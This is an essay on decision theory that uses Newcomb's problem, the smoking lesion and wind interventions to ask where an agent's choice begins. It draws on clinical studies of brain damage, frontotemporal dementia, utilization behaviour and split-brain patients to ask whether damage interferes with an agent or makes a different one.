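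In *Decision*, Jeffrey questions whether Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. Such a problem may specify both how well acts predict the contents of the box and how well the contents predict acts. Suppose that 99% of one-boxers find the million and 99% of two-boxers don't, and that 99% of full boxes go to one-boxers and 99% of empty ones to two-boxers. These figures are consistent only if half of all players take one box. A player who applies them to herself must therefore put her chance of one-boxing at 50% the whole time she is deciding. This objection doesn't apply to Neal's version of the problem, which fixes only how accurate the forecast is for each choice.

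### Is the player's will like the wind?

When an intervention sets a variable, the variable's value is no longer evidence of its usual causes. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives the example of an experiment that pays people to take something that health-conscious people tend to take anyway. Taking it for the money is not evidence of being health-conscious.

Wind can intervene on the boxes in the same way. Suppose half of all players decide on one box, and the predictor is right about 99% of decisions. On calm days, players who end up with both boxes find the million 1% of the time. On windy days, a gust blows both boxes into every player's lap, whatever the player decided. Players with both boxes then find the million 50% of the time, because half of them had decided on one box. Having the transparent box is no longer a sign that the opaque one is empty, and it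 adds $1,000.

The wind counts as an intervention only if the predictor ignored it. A predictor who forecast the whole region would have foreseen the wind and left the box empty. The forecast would then link the wind to the box's contents, and an intervention has to be independent of them.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), ask in effect whether the player's will is like that wind. They argue that much of the dispute between CDT and EDT turns on whether we condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. For Newcomb's problem, the argument goes as follows:

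1. Every player should choose the option with the higher expected payoff, using conditional probabilities.
2. If the player sees her choice as the product of its usual causes, such as her character, then one-boxing is evidence that the predictor expected it. She should take one box, as EDT recommends.
3. If she sees herself as intervening, her choice is cut off from those causes and tells her nothing about the forecast. She should take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

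On this view, the two theories share a standard of rational choice but disagree about what kind of event a choice is. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that Glymour and Meek take no position on whether players should see themselves as intervening. Jeffrey comes close to saying they should when he describes a decision-maker as someone who regards the probabilities of the options as "driving the mechanism, not driven by it".

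But the predictor studies the usual causes of the player's choice, so an intervention by her will would be as hard to forecast as an unforeseen gust. A player who thought she was intervening should therefore expect the forecast of her choice to be no better than a guess, and she would no longer be facing Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it. If CDT depended on the player's belief that she was intervening, its advice would be right only for a different problem.

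According to Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, CDT doesn't require the player to believe that an intervention has happened, only to suppose one when comparing what each act would bring about. Gallow describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that contain the same amount of money. Each holds $100 if a reliable predictor expected the player to take Lefty, and $10 if the predictor expected Righty. EDT recommends Lefty, and would have the player pay up to $90 for it. CDT is indifferent. A follower of CDT can agree that taking Lefty is excellent evidence that both boxes hold $100, while pointing out that taking Righty would have got the same money.

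This answer seems right, and it means that CDT and EDT do disagree about how to choose. Sjölander's definitions support it, since followers of the two theories can have the same model of the world and still maximise different quantities calculated from it.

### If the predictor has a crystal ball

A predictor who works from causes can foresee a gust only by studying the weather, and may have to model much of the world. A crystal ball that showed the table at the end of the game would show a box moved by the wind as easily as one moved by the player. Gallow calls such a source an oracle. Its reports about future events are generally accurate and are caused by those events.

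The direction of causation matters to CDT. If an oracle's report determines what goes into the opaque box, the final position of the boxes causes the earlier contents, so the player's decision influences whether the million is there. With r = 0.99 and w = 0.1, CDT favours deciding on one box by $783,200, exactly as EDT does when an ordinary predictor forecasts the region. Cavalcanti (2009) points out in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* that CDT needs an account of which events lie outside an act's influence. Those events usually include everything in the past, but with an oracle they would not.

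In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) uses crystal balls to question this division between evidence and causes. He starts from David Lewis's principle that a person who knows the chance of an event should normally have exactly that much confidence that it will happen. Lewis made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as a reliable look into a crystal ball, and held that such evidence should override the known chance. Price argues that in some decision problems this exception commits Lewis to following EDT, even though Lewis was a firm two-boxer.

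Price's remedy is to define causation partly by the way beliefs about causes guide the conditional probabilities used in EDT. In the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, the choice would then count as a cause of the earlier prediction, and the player should take one box. In more realistic versions, Price sides with CDT. His proposal would reconcile the two theories, but it would also let a player cause a past event merely because her choice is evidence of it.

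Gallow's example of two Christmas presents shows why a defender of CDT would resist. You and your sister each have a present. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and you are about to put a decorative sticker on one of them. An oracle tells you that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends the idea of intervention to problems with crystal balls, and according to Gallow his theory requires you to put the sticker on your own present if you want the toy. Gallow replies that the sticker can't change what is inside. The oracle in this example reports the outcome but didn't pack the presents, so Gallow's reply doesn't count against one-boxing when an oracle fills the box.

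Suppose an ordinary predictor has already filled the box, and there is a 10% chance of a gust that reverses the outcome. An oracle then tells the player that the gust will come, whatever she decides. She should decide on one box, because the wind will bring her the other one as well. A version of CDT that still used the 10% chance would recommend deciding on both, which would cost her $1,000. Gallow gives a similar example, in which an oracle has foreseen that a coin will land tails and such a theory still recommends betting on heads. He concludes that most existing versions of CDT need revising so that their recommendations reflect what the player knows about how a chance event will turn out.

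## Does brain damage interfere with the agent or make a different one?

The wind acts on the player from outside, but a stroke acts on the tissue the player decides with. This makes it harder to say whether the stroke interfered with the player's choice or changed who was choosing. Suppose Ruth has always intended to take one box, until a stroke changes how she reasons and she decides to take both. A different stroke might affect only her arm. Her winnings depend on when the damage happens and what it affects.

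| Damage | Predictor's forecast | What Ruth does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke changes her reasoning before the predictor scans her brain | Both boxes | Decides on both and takes both | $1,000 |
| An unforeseen stroke changes her reasoning between the scan and the choice | One box | Decides on both and takes both | $1,001,000 |
| A stroke jerks her arm after she has decided | One box, for a correct forecast of the decision; both, for a correct forecast of the body | Decides on one, but her arm sweeps up both | $1,001,000 or $1,000 |

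If the stroke comes between the scan and the choice, we know what Ruth wins but not whether the forecast was correct. If she is still the same agent, the predictor was wrong about her decision. If the stroke made a different agent, the forecast was about someone who never played, like Cassandra's forecast when a friend replaced the contestant who fell ill.

### Damage that the predictor can see

Damage before the scan causes the least difficulty, because the predictor examines the brain that will make the choice. An impairment can even make a player easier to predict. Schwarz gives an example in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. You swallow a pill that stops you forming new memories for a few minutes. An experimenter then shows you $10 in a transparent box and an opaque box that holds either $1,000 or nothing. You faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and the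 opaque box holds the $1,000 only if you took just that box then. The pill affects your memory the same way both days, so yesterday's choice is a good guide to today's.

Other kinds of damage make choices easy to predict because they replace reasoning altogether. A reader of Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009), a forum post about how agents should reason about options they won't take, imagined a predictor who looks only at a dot on the player's forehead. Everyone with a red dot so far has had a mental dysfunction that makes them answer every question with "one box!", while everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain and taken both boxes. The reader thought the decision theories under discussion would recommend two-boxing because the choice doesn't affect the dot.

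The predictor is always right about what the body of a player with a red dot will do, but it is doubtful that the player decides anything. Someone who would answer "one box!" when asked the time isn't responding to the payoffs, and would give the same answer even if the opaque box contained a bomb. This player isn't an agent by the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because the player's behaviour wouldn't adapt if its effects changed.

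### Can an agent allow for its own errors?

If the damage comes after the scan, the player may want to allow for it when choosing. Salamon's post provides a way to describe the problem using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, in which each variable depends on its direct causes. An agent considers an option by intervening on one variable, as in Sjölander's account of CDT.

Salamon asks which variable agents should set when they consider their options, and describes three possibilities:

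- Agents who set their action take both boxes, as CDT recommends, because the action doesn't cause the prediction.
- Agents who set their "innards", the physical circuitry between their senses and their actions, take one box, because the predictor scans that circuitry.
- Agents who set the output of the abstract computation they carry out also take one box, as FDT recommends.

Damage after the scan weakens both arguments for one-boxing. Ruth's circuitry no longer quite matches what the predictor scanned, and she may no longer be carrying out the computation that the predictor worked out.

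Two of Salamon's readers argued about how to represent this. One, the proposer, liked setting the output of a computation, but pointed out that hardware can fail, for example when a cosmic ray strikes it. The proposer accepted that such errors might be too rare to matter, but thought a decision theory should at least be able to describe them. People can consider that they might have brain damage, and an agent's decision theory should let it do the same.

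The other reader, a sceptic, saw no need for a new theory. A predictor who wants to be right as often as possible should ignore rare errors and forecast what the undamaged algorithm would return. Pearl's diagrams also give every variable an error term for omitted causes, which already covers the cosmic ray unless the same ray affects another variable.

The proposer then suggested a different diagram:

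1. The physical state of the player's brain selects one algorithm from all the possible ones.
2. That algorithm produces the player's choice.
3. The predictor examines the brain and works out which algorithm it selects.
4. A cosmic ray may then change the selection, so that the player runs algorithm 1B although the predictor modelled algorithm 1A.

In this diagram, an error makes the player correctly carry out a different computation, rather than carry out the original one incorrectly. If we identify the agent with the algorithm, even an error caused by a single stray particle can make a different agent.

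The two readers disagreed about which variable the player should set. The proposer chose the selection of the algorithm, or the algorithm that the player runs. The sceptic objected that setting a variable cuts it off from its causes. In the proposer's diagram, the selection and the forecast are connected only through their shared causes, so a player who sets the selection has to treat the forecast as unrelated to the choice, which would remove the argument for one-boxing. The sceptic therefore preferred to set the state of the brain, which influences both the forecast and the choice.

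The proposer replied that the choice and the forecast remain connected as long as nobody knows what the algorithm will return. This is true of ordinary inference, but an intervention cuts a variable off from its causes whether or not anyone knows its value, so the sceptic was right about the diagram. The sceptic later suggested repairing the diagram by adding an arrow from the selection to the forecast and letting the error term for the choice represent any later malfunction.

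The proposer finally suggested that perhaps the player should be uncertain which variable the choice sets. The player would work out what follows from setting each candidate variable, and weight each result by the probability that the choice sets that variable. The sceptic thought that a diagram with two linked copies of the same network could represent this.

### How likely would the damage have to be?

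We can apply this suggestion to Ruth. Let q be the probability that she now runs a different procedure from the one the predictor scanned, and suppose she can't tell whether she does.

If she still runs the old procedure, setting its output affects both her act and the forecast, and one-boxing is better by (2r − 1)M − K. If she runs a new procedure, whose output is unrelated to the forecast, setting it affects only her act, and two-boxing is better by K. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

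(1 − q)[(2r − 1)M − K] − qK = (1 − q)(2r − 1)M − K.

EDT leads to the same formula if her choice is no evidence about whether she has suffered damage. With probability q, the choice tells her nothing about what is in the box, and otherwise it is as informative as in the standard problem. One-boxing is better when

(1 − q)(2r − 1)M > K

q < 1 − K/[(2r − 1)M].

| Accuracy of the forecast if the procedure hasn't changed (r) | One-boxing is better if q is below |
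|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.995 |
| 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 0.501 | 0.5 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time about undamaged players, Ruth should take one box unless she is about 99.9% sure that her procedure has changed. A stroke is far less likely than that. If about 12 million people a year have a stroke in a world of 8 billion, the average person's chance of having one is about one in six million in a given hour and one in 35,000 over the week between a scan and a game. Even if a player's risk were a hundred times the average, it would give her no reason to change her choice.

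The calculation can fail if the choice is a symptom of the damage. Suppose that undamaged players of Ruth's type always take both boxes, while damaged ones choose at random. A player who takes one box knows that she has suffered damage after the scan. The chance that the opaque box holds the million is only 1% whichever choice she makes, because the predictor examined a two-boxer. She can expect $10,000 from one box and $11,000 from both, so EDT recommends taking both for any q above zero. She is in the same position as Alf, whose lapses the predictor couldn't foresee. FDT still follows the formula, because if her old procedure had returned one-boxing, the predictor would probably have filled the box.

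In another forum discussion, a participant argued that strokes would cause some forecasts to fail even if players had only two seconds to answer. The participant assumed 5 million stroke deaths a year among 5 billion people. If the predictor asked everyone on Earth once, the participant thought it "about even money" that someone would die of a stroke before answering.

The odds are lower than that. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 5 million deaths a year is about 0.32 expected deaths in two seconds. If the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one is

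1 − e^(−0.32) ≈ 0.27.

The odds would be even if the players took about 4.4 seconds. At 0.32 deaths in 5 billion games, a stroke would kill a player in about one game in 16 billion. The predictor under discussion is wrong once in a billion games, and could ignore fatal strokes and still keep that record.

A death is also an odd example of a failed forecast, because a player who dies before answering hasn't taken one box or two and may not have decided on either. A milder stroke that changes the player's mind is a clearer example. Another participant asked why the predictor couldn't foresee the stroke's effects too. The first answered that the predictor would still be running a simulation begun before the stroke, and that even a gamma ray striking one neuron could make the forecast wrong. The reply was that this assumes details about the predictor that the thought experiment doesn't include.

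### A lesion that causes both the choice and the harm

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion that exists before the choice causes both smoking and lung cancer. LessWrong's *Smoking lesion* explains that once we know whether someone has the lesion, smoking gives no further information about cancer. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, because in this problem smoking doesn't cause cancer. A simple version of EDT recommends not smoking, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion.

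Defenders of EDT usually reply that the lesion causes a craving, which already gives the person the evidence that smoking would provide. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence.

Suppose that 500 people in a group of 1,000 have the lesion. Of these, 450 have a craving, compared with 50 of the other 500. People with a craving smoke 80% of the time and people without one smoke 20% of the time, whether or not they have the lesion. The table shows what percentage of each group has the lesion.

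| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74% | 26% |
| People with a craving | 90% | 90% |
| People without a craving | 10% | 10% |

Someone who doesn't know whether she has the craving would regard smoking as very bad news. Once she knows, she learns nothing more about her risk of cancer by smoking, so EDT recommends smoking if she would enjoy it.

Schwarz points out that this defence assumes that the lesion works through a desire and that people know their own desires. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a gene that also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies, and Schwarz agrees, that the person can then choose only whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. The gene interferes after the decision, as the wind does when it pushes the player's arm, so Hedden's view that the options are decisions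 fits this case well.

Schwarz finds the second assumption more doubtful. Decision theory requires people to choose what best serves their desires, and they could do this without knowing them. Ahmed suggests that people discover their desires by deliberating, since someone who finds herself deciding to smoke learns that she wants to. Schwarz answers that smoking is still bad news while she is undecided. Once she is certain she will smoke, EDT can no longer assign an expected value to not smoking, so the evidence comes too late to help.

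Schwarz then describes a gene that causes a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers prefer smoking and getting cancer to doing neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. One person lacks the gene but doesn't know it. She slightly prefers smoking, but would much rather avoid cancer. If she doesn't smoke, she can be confident that she isn't a carrier, so EDT recommends not smoking, while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz isn't completely sure the example is coherent, but thinks it is a problem for EDT if it is.

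The carriers in this example reason as well as anyone else and act on what they want. Levinstein and Soares describe an agent as an algorithm combined with beliefs and values. By that description, the gene makes a different agent, although the algorithm may be the same, and a person deciding whether to smoke is partly finding out which agent she is.

Another participant in the forum discussions reversed the connection between the lesion and the choice. In this version, a predictor examines people before birth and gives a cancer-causing lesion to those it expects to smoke. The lesion doesn't influence their choice, but results from the forecast, as the empty box does in Newcomb's problem. The participant considered the two problems the same and recommended not smoking. A defender of CDT would smoke, for the same reason they would take both boxes.

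### A device that steers the choice

Another participant proposed a game in which the predictor decides what the player will do. The predictor first decides whether to put the million in the opaque box, then hides a device there that influences the player's brain. The device makes the player take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. The influence is so subtle that the player seems to be deciding in the ordinary way. The participant thought that anyone who would take one box in this game should also refuse to smoke in the lesion problem.

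A critic replied that the player has no choice to make, because the player's act depends on how the predictor set the device, so the player might as well not bother thinking. The inventor answered that the device works by giving the player certain thoughts, which then lead to a decision in the usual way. The inventor argued that if this meant the player wasn't deciding, then no one decides, because the laws of physics determine what everyone thinks.

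The critic's best answer was that most causes of a decision do not adjust to the person deciding. In ordinary life, a different person in the same chair might choose differently, but in the game with the device, the predictor would adjust the influence so that anyone in the chair did the same thing. Another participant imagined a predictor who knows that a picture of a fish, shown at the right moment, will make this player take one box. If the player had seen the picture by chance, we would still call the choice the player's own, so the participant asked why the predictor's knowledge should matter. The critic replied that a player with a different mind might have ignored a picture found by chance, but the predictor would have shown that player a different picture.

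This distinction is convincing, and it also separates the device from an ordinary lesion, which doesn't monitor or correct its owner's reasoning. Someone whose lesion causes a craving might still refuse a cigarette that would kill her immediately. She weighs the craving along with her other reasons, much as a hungry person weighs hunger, and there is good reason to count it as part of her. But if the device produces the same act whatever she weighs, her reasoning doesn't affect what she does.

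Someone else suggested that the player and the device might together make one larger agent. If the predictor implants a chip in the player's brain, the brain and chip could be making the decision together. This wouldn't obviously change if the chip were outside the skull and connected by radio, or if the predictor did the chip's calculations in its own head. The critic accepted that the combination might be making decisions, but objected that the question about the boxes was for the player alone.

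This resembles the question of whether Nora's notebook is part of her, but Nora wrote her instruction to serve her own aims, while the device serves the predictor's. If taking one box began to cost the player money, Nora would want to change her notebook, but the device would keep producing whichever act the predictor had chosen. The device therefore seems to belong to the predictor, even if it is inside the player's skull. A predictor who controls such a device is always right about the player's decision but doesn't need to forecast it.

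Another forum writer gave a different reason for treating a lesion as separate from the agent. We can easily imagine a lesion outside the main part of the brain whose hormones never reach the main part, but it is much harder to imagine a brain whose decision doesn't match what it decided. We can therefore imagine the lesion having no influence and still be talking about the same person. This reasoning works for a lesion that sends a signal from elsewhere, but it helps less with a stroke that destroys part of the tissue Ruth uses to compare payoffs, because there is no separate signal to block.

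### What patients with brain damage choose

Clinical studies suggest that lasting brain damage can change how people choose without removing their ability to choose. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Each card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry losses. Overall, a player loses $250 after ten cards from either $100 deck and gains $250 after ten from either $50 deck.

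Healthy players usually learn to prefer the decks with smaller prizes. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, keep drawing from the losing decks. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, these patients also lack the changes in skin conductance that precede healthy players' draws. They seem to rely mostly on very recent results. Their intelligence and memory are often normal, so a failure to understand the game doesn't fully explain their choices.

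These patients respond to payoffs, but they give too little weight to long-term results. The damage affects one draw after another in a similar way, so a predictor who scanned the patients after the injury could probably learn how they choose. The damage is therefore more like a new procedure than a cosmic ray that disrupts a single calculation. However, a Newcomb player doesn't have to learn from earlier draws or give up an immediate prize for a later one, so poor results on this task help little in forecasting which boxes a patient would take. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that damage to the amygdala, the striatum or another part of the prefrontal cortex can also lead to poor results, so the task doesn't identify one part of the brain as the decider.

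A progressive disease makes it even harder to say when a new procedure has replaced the old one. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on a disease that gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. In one study, patients with normal results on standard tests did worse than healthy people in the later rounds of the gambling task, when they should have learned which decks to avoid. In another, high-functioning patients did about as well as healthy people, though individuals varied widely. A predictor who relied on an old scan might therefore do well with one patient and badly with another who had the same diagnosis.

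The disease can also change some decisions without changing similar ones. Tavakolan Haghighi and colleagues describe a study in which participants considered a runaway trolley about to kill five people. When participants could save the five by flipping a switch that would send the trolley towards one person, patients with the behavioural form of the disease answered much like people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a bridge, 90% of the patients with the behavioural form approved, compared with 45% of each of the other groups. They also answered faster and reported less discomfort.

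A predictor who had modelled such a patient before the illness might still be right about the switch but wrong about the bridge. For Newcomb's problem, the predictor needs to know only whether the illness has changed how the patient chooses between the boxes. Other changes would not make the forecast less accurate, even if they led the patient's family to say that he is no longer the same person.

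### When the movement comes without a decision

Some patients pick up and use objects just because they are within reach. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reviews reports of this condition, which the neurologist Lhermitte described in 1983. In Lhermitte's test, the examiner places an object in the patient's hands. A healthy person might ask what to do with it, but the patient uses it. The patient notices no mismatch between the action and any intention, and claims to have wanted to do it.

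How often doctors observe this behaviour depends partly on how they test for it. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a study by Besnard and colleagues of 60 patients, 30 of whom had frontal damage. Lhermitte's method produced the behaviour in three of the 30. Twelve of them showed it when the examiner suddenly uncovered objects in front of them as they described an everyday activity. No patient showed it when the examiner left objects nearby during another task. Results for frontotemporal dementia also vary, from about 80% of patients in one study to none in another.

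One explanation is that familiar objects trigger routines, as seeing scissors might trigger cutting, and that a supervisory system in the frontal lobes normally holds back the unsuitable ones. Damage to that system would let them run. A patient with this damage might take both boxes because both are on the table, so a predictor would need to know what the patient will see as well as how the patient reasons. The setting can matter even more in severe cases. One patient, a former teacher, entered a lecture room with a board and pens and began to treat his doctors as pupils.

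Such a patient may not have decided to take the boxes. His own account supports a forecast that he will decide to take both, but people's sense of what they intended is unreliable. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* describes patients with alien hand syndrome, whose hand may grasp or throw an object without their feeling that they intended it. By contrast, stimulating the brain can cause a movement that feels willed, and some people with Huntington's disease experience their involuntary movements as voluntary.

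Changing the payoffs would be a better test than asking the patient. Suppose we tell him that he must pay $10,000 if he takes the transparent box, and he understands this and wants to avoid the charge. If he leaves that box alone, he is probably deciding, even if his illness has changed how he decides. If he explains that he should take only the opaque box and then picks up both, the movement probably didn't come from his deliberation. A predictor who had forecast that he would decide on one box may then have been right, even though he picked up both and even if he later claims to have wanted both.

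## How many deciders do split-brain patients and people with multiple personalities have?

A movement that doesn't come from the deliberation a patient describes may still come from other deliberation in the same brain. This possibility is clearest in split-brain patients, who have had surgery that separates the two hemispheres of the upper brain, and in people with dissociative identity disorder (formerly called multiple personality disorder), who appear to switch between distinct identities.

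### Why surgeons cut the corpus callosum

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that connects the hemispheres. An epileptic seizure usually starts on one side of the brain, and the most violent kind quickly spreads to the other. Surgeons hoped cutting the bundle would keep one hemisphere free of the seizure, so the patient could stay conscious and not collapse.

Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, describes how slowly researchers noticed the side effects of split-brain surgery. The surgeon van Wagenen performed the first operations around 1940 (34 operations on 28 patients, by a careful later count). The neurologist Akelaitis examined the patients and found very little change in their behaviour, probably in part because van Wagenen had not cut all the way through the corpus callosum. One neurophysiologist joked that the only demonstrable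 function of the corpus callosum was to spread seizures.

Surgeons revived the operation in 1962 with a patient named Bill Jenkins. Afterwards, a psychologist asked him to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. He scored zero using both hands, as the test required. The neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen and a graduate student, Michael Gazzaniga, persuaded the psychologist to let Jenkins try one hand at a time, and he did well with his left. The right hemisphere mostly controls the left hand, so they had found a way to test that hemisphere by itself.

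The operation is now rare, and most of what we know comes from a small number of patients who differ from one another. In some, the surgeon also cut smaller connections between the hemispheres, and many had brain injuries before the operation.

### How to show a picture to one hemisphere

To show a picture to only one hemisphere, the experimenter asks the patient to look at a mark in the middle of a screen, then flashes the picture to one side of the mark, too briefly for the patient to look towards it. A picture on the left goes to the right hemisphere, and a picture on the right goes to the left hemisphere. Covering one eye would not work, because each eye sends signals to both hemispheres. In most people, the corpus callosum then carries the information to the other hemisphere, but in a split-brain patient much of it stays on one side.

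The experimenter also chooses how the patient responds. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech and mainly controls the right hand. Schechter describes an experiment that Gazzaniga's supervisor, Roger Sperry, reported in 1968:

1. A dollar sign appears on the left of the screen and a question mark on the right.
2. The experimenter asks the patient what he saw, and he says he saw a question mark.
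3. He closes his eyes and draws what he saw with his left hand. He draws a dollar sign.
4. With his eyes still closed, he says that he has drawn a question mark.
5. He opens his eyes and corrects himself, but may say that he drew the dollar sign by mistake.

The information about the dollar sign reached the hemisphere that controls the drawing hand but not the one that produces speech. Touch gives similar results. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports the neuroscientist Michael Miller's example of a patient who holds a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed. The patient can't say what it is, but he combs his hair when asked to use it.

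Sperry's earlier experiments on animals came closer to testing separate choices. He and Ronald Myers also cut the point where the optic nerves cross, so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. They could then train an animal to choose Os over Xs with one eye open and the reverse with the other, without either habit interfering with the other. The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome* quotes Sperry's conclusion that each hemisphere had "its independent mental sphere".

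This is good evidence that each hemisphere had its own memory, but weaker evidence of two deciders, because the animal used one eye at a time. A single decider could also learn to choose different letters in different circumstances, as drivers learn to keep left in one country and right in another. Stronger evidence would be the two hemispheres making incompatible choices at the same time.

### Explanations after the event

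Split-brain patients often explain actions whose causes they can't report. In one experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. His right hand then chose a chicken from a set of cards, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere.

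A recent case shows the same tendency. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) asked a patient known as TJ to copy patterns with coloured blocks. She couldn't even form a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then completed five of six patterns with her left hand.

These explanations make a patient's own account poor evidence about how many deciders there are. Split-brain patients usually say that they feel unchanged after surgery, but that report comes from the speaking hemisphere, which can confidently explain the left hand's actions without information about what caused them. If the right hemisphere did make separate decisions, patients might well describe them as their own.

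### When the hands disagree

In the days, weeks or months after surgery, a patient may say that her left hand won't do what she wants. Schechter notes that some trouble can last longer. The left hand may unbutton a shirt while the right hand is buttoning it, push away a paper she is trying to read, or take things from a supermarket shelf that she doesn't intend to buy. In 1945, Akelaitis described a conflict between "the desired act and the actually performed act", although most of his tests found nothing.

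Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens. Schechter says that patients often complain of lasting trouble with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by 12 researchers with differing views, places most of the striking incidents soon after surgery. It also notes that researchers have not systematically observed patients outside the laboratory in much detail.

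Neurologists use the term "alien hand" for several conditions. After damage to the frontal lobes, the hand typically grasps nearby objects and may not let go. After damage further back in the brain, the arm may drift or rise, and sometimes feels as if it belongs to someone else. In split-brain patients, who know the hand is theirs, the most distinctive sign is that one hand works against the other.

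Such a conflict doesn't always require two decisions. The sight of a button could trigger the habit of undoing it, as nearby objects trigger actions in patients with utilization behaviour. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* gives an example that suggests two decisions more strongly, in which a patient knows what she wants to wear but one hand reaches for something else. If that hand reached for the same garment every time, even after someone moved the garment to a different shelf, a choice would explain this better than a triggered movement.

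### Can either hand answer for both hemispheres?

In the standard account, a patient can respond to something on the left of the screen only with the left hand, and to something on the right only with the right hand or in words. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested this on two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. The patients couldn't compare two pictures on opposite sides of the screen, as the standard account predicts. But they could report the presence and location of objects anywhere on the screen, with either hand or in words. They also identified objects much more often than chance would predict.

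The side on which a picture appeared still mattered. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was better at matching pictures on the left of the screen and better at choosing names for those on the right, whichever hand he used. Pinto, de Haan and Lamme (2017), in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited*, interpret results like these as evidence of one conscious agent whose perception is split.

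Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the hemispheres may exchange information through the patient's own movements, a process called cross-cueing. In Schechter's example, a patient's right hemisphere has received the word "cat". His left finger could trace the letters on the back of his right hand, so that the left hemisphere receives them by touch. An experimenter may not be able to see smaller cues, such as slight movements of the eyes or face.

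Cross-cueing would work best when there is little to communicate. One yes-or-no signal can show whether something appeared, and two can pick out one of four positions, but identifying an object from an unlimited range would take many more. This could explain why patients are usually better at reporting where something is than what it is. But a rival explanation predicts the same pattern. Deeper brain structures that surgeons leave intact combine information about position from both sides of the visual field, and could pass it to both hemispheres. De Haan and colleagues add that each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side.

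According to Discover magazine, Pinto and colleagues acknowledged that both patients had their surgery decades earlier and may since have developed new ways of combining information.

*Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of one of these patients, DDC, found that he was very poor at matching two pictures on opposite sides of the screen but felt confident in his answers. He could combine information from both sides if the task forced him to work slowly, one step at a time. The study suggests a slow, conscious route between the hemispheres. But a slow task also allows more time for cross-cueing, so this result fits both explanations.

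Even if we knew how the information crossed between the hemispheres, we couldn't infer that there was only one decider. When only one of two people hears a question, that person can repeat it to the other, and then both can answer. MacKay and MacKay taught a patient a game in which his right hemisphere received a number, he guessed it aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until the guess was right. De Haan and colleagues point out that the patient may have known the number all along and needed help only to say it, even though the game looks like two agents communicating.

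### Complete and partial cuts

Bekir and colleagues tested four patients in Germany between six months and about seven years after surgery. Surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum in three of them. In the fourth, known as BT, the surgeon had to stop early and left about one centimetre of fibres at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched one of a blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient had to indicate the same finger or the matching finger on the other hand. In another, the patient had to name an object held in the left hand.

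| Patient | Cut | Touch located on the same hand | Touch located on the other hand | Objects in the left hand named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Complete | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Complete | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Complete | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| BT | Partial | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

TJ's results are the clearest. She insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, but located every touch to it when she answered with that hand. BT showed no sign of a divided brain in any test, although Bekir and colleagues had expected his hemispheres to share only visual information.

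Some of the other evidence is thin. A patient guessing among five objects would name at least three out of five correctly about 6% of the time, so NR's score narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some information may still have reached his speaking hemisphere. NR also copied all the block patterns with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

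Bekir and colleagues conclude that these patients showed no unified control of movement, and suggest that cross-cueing may explain Pinto and colleagues' results. But their bedside test of vision required only spoken answers, so it didn't compare the two hands as Pinto and colleagues had. In March 2026, Miller reported a test closer to Pinto and colleagues' at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society session *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Some of the German patients had repeated a computerised version of the earlier task while a camera tracked their eyes, and Miller's team found no sign of unified control. His abstract doesn't give the number of patients or their scores. At the same session, de Haan continued to argue that the operation need not create two conscious agents. The two patients he described had answered equally well with either hand, even when they were highly confident.

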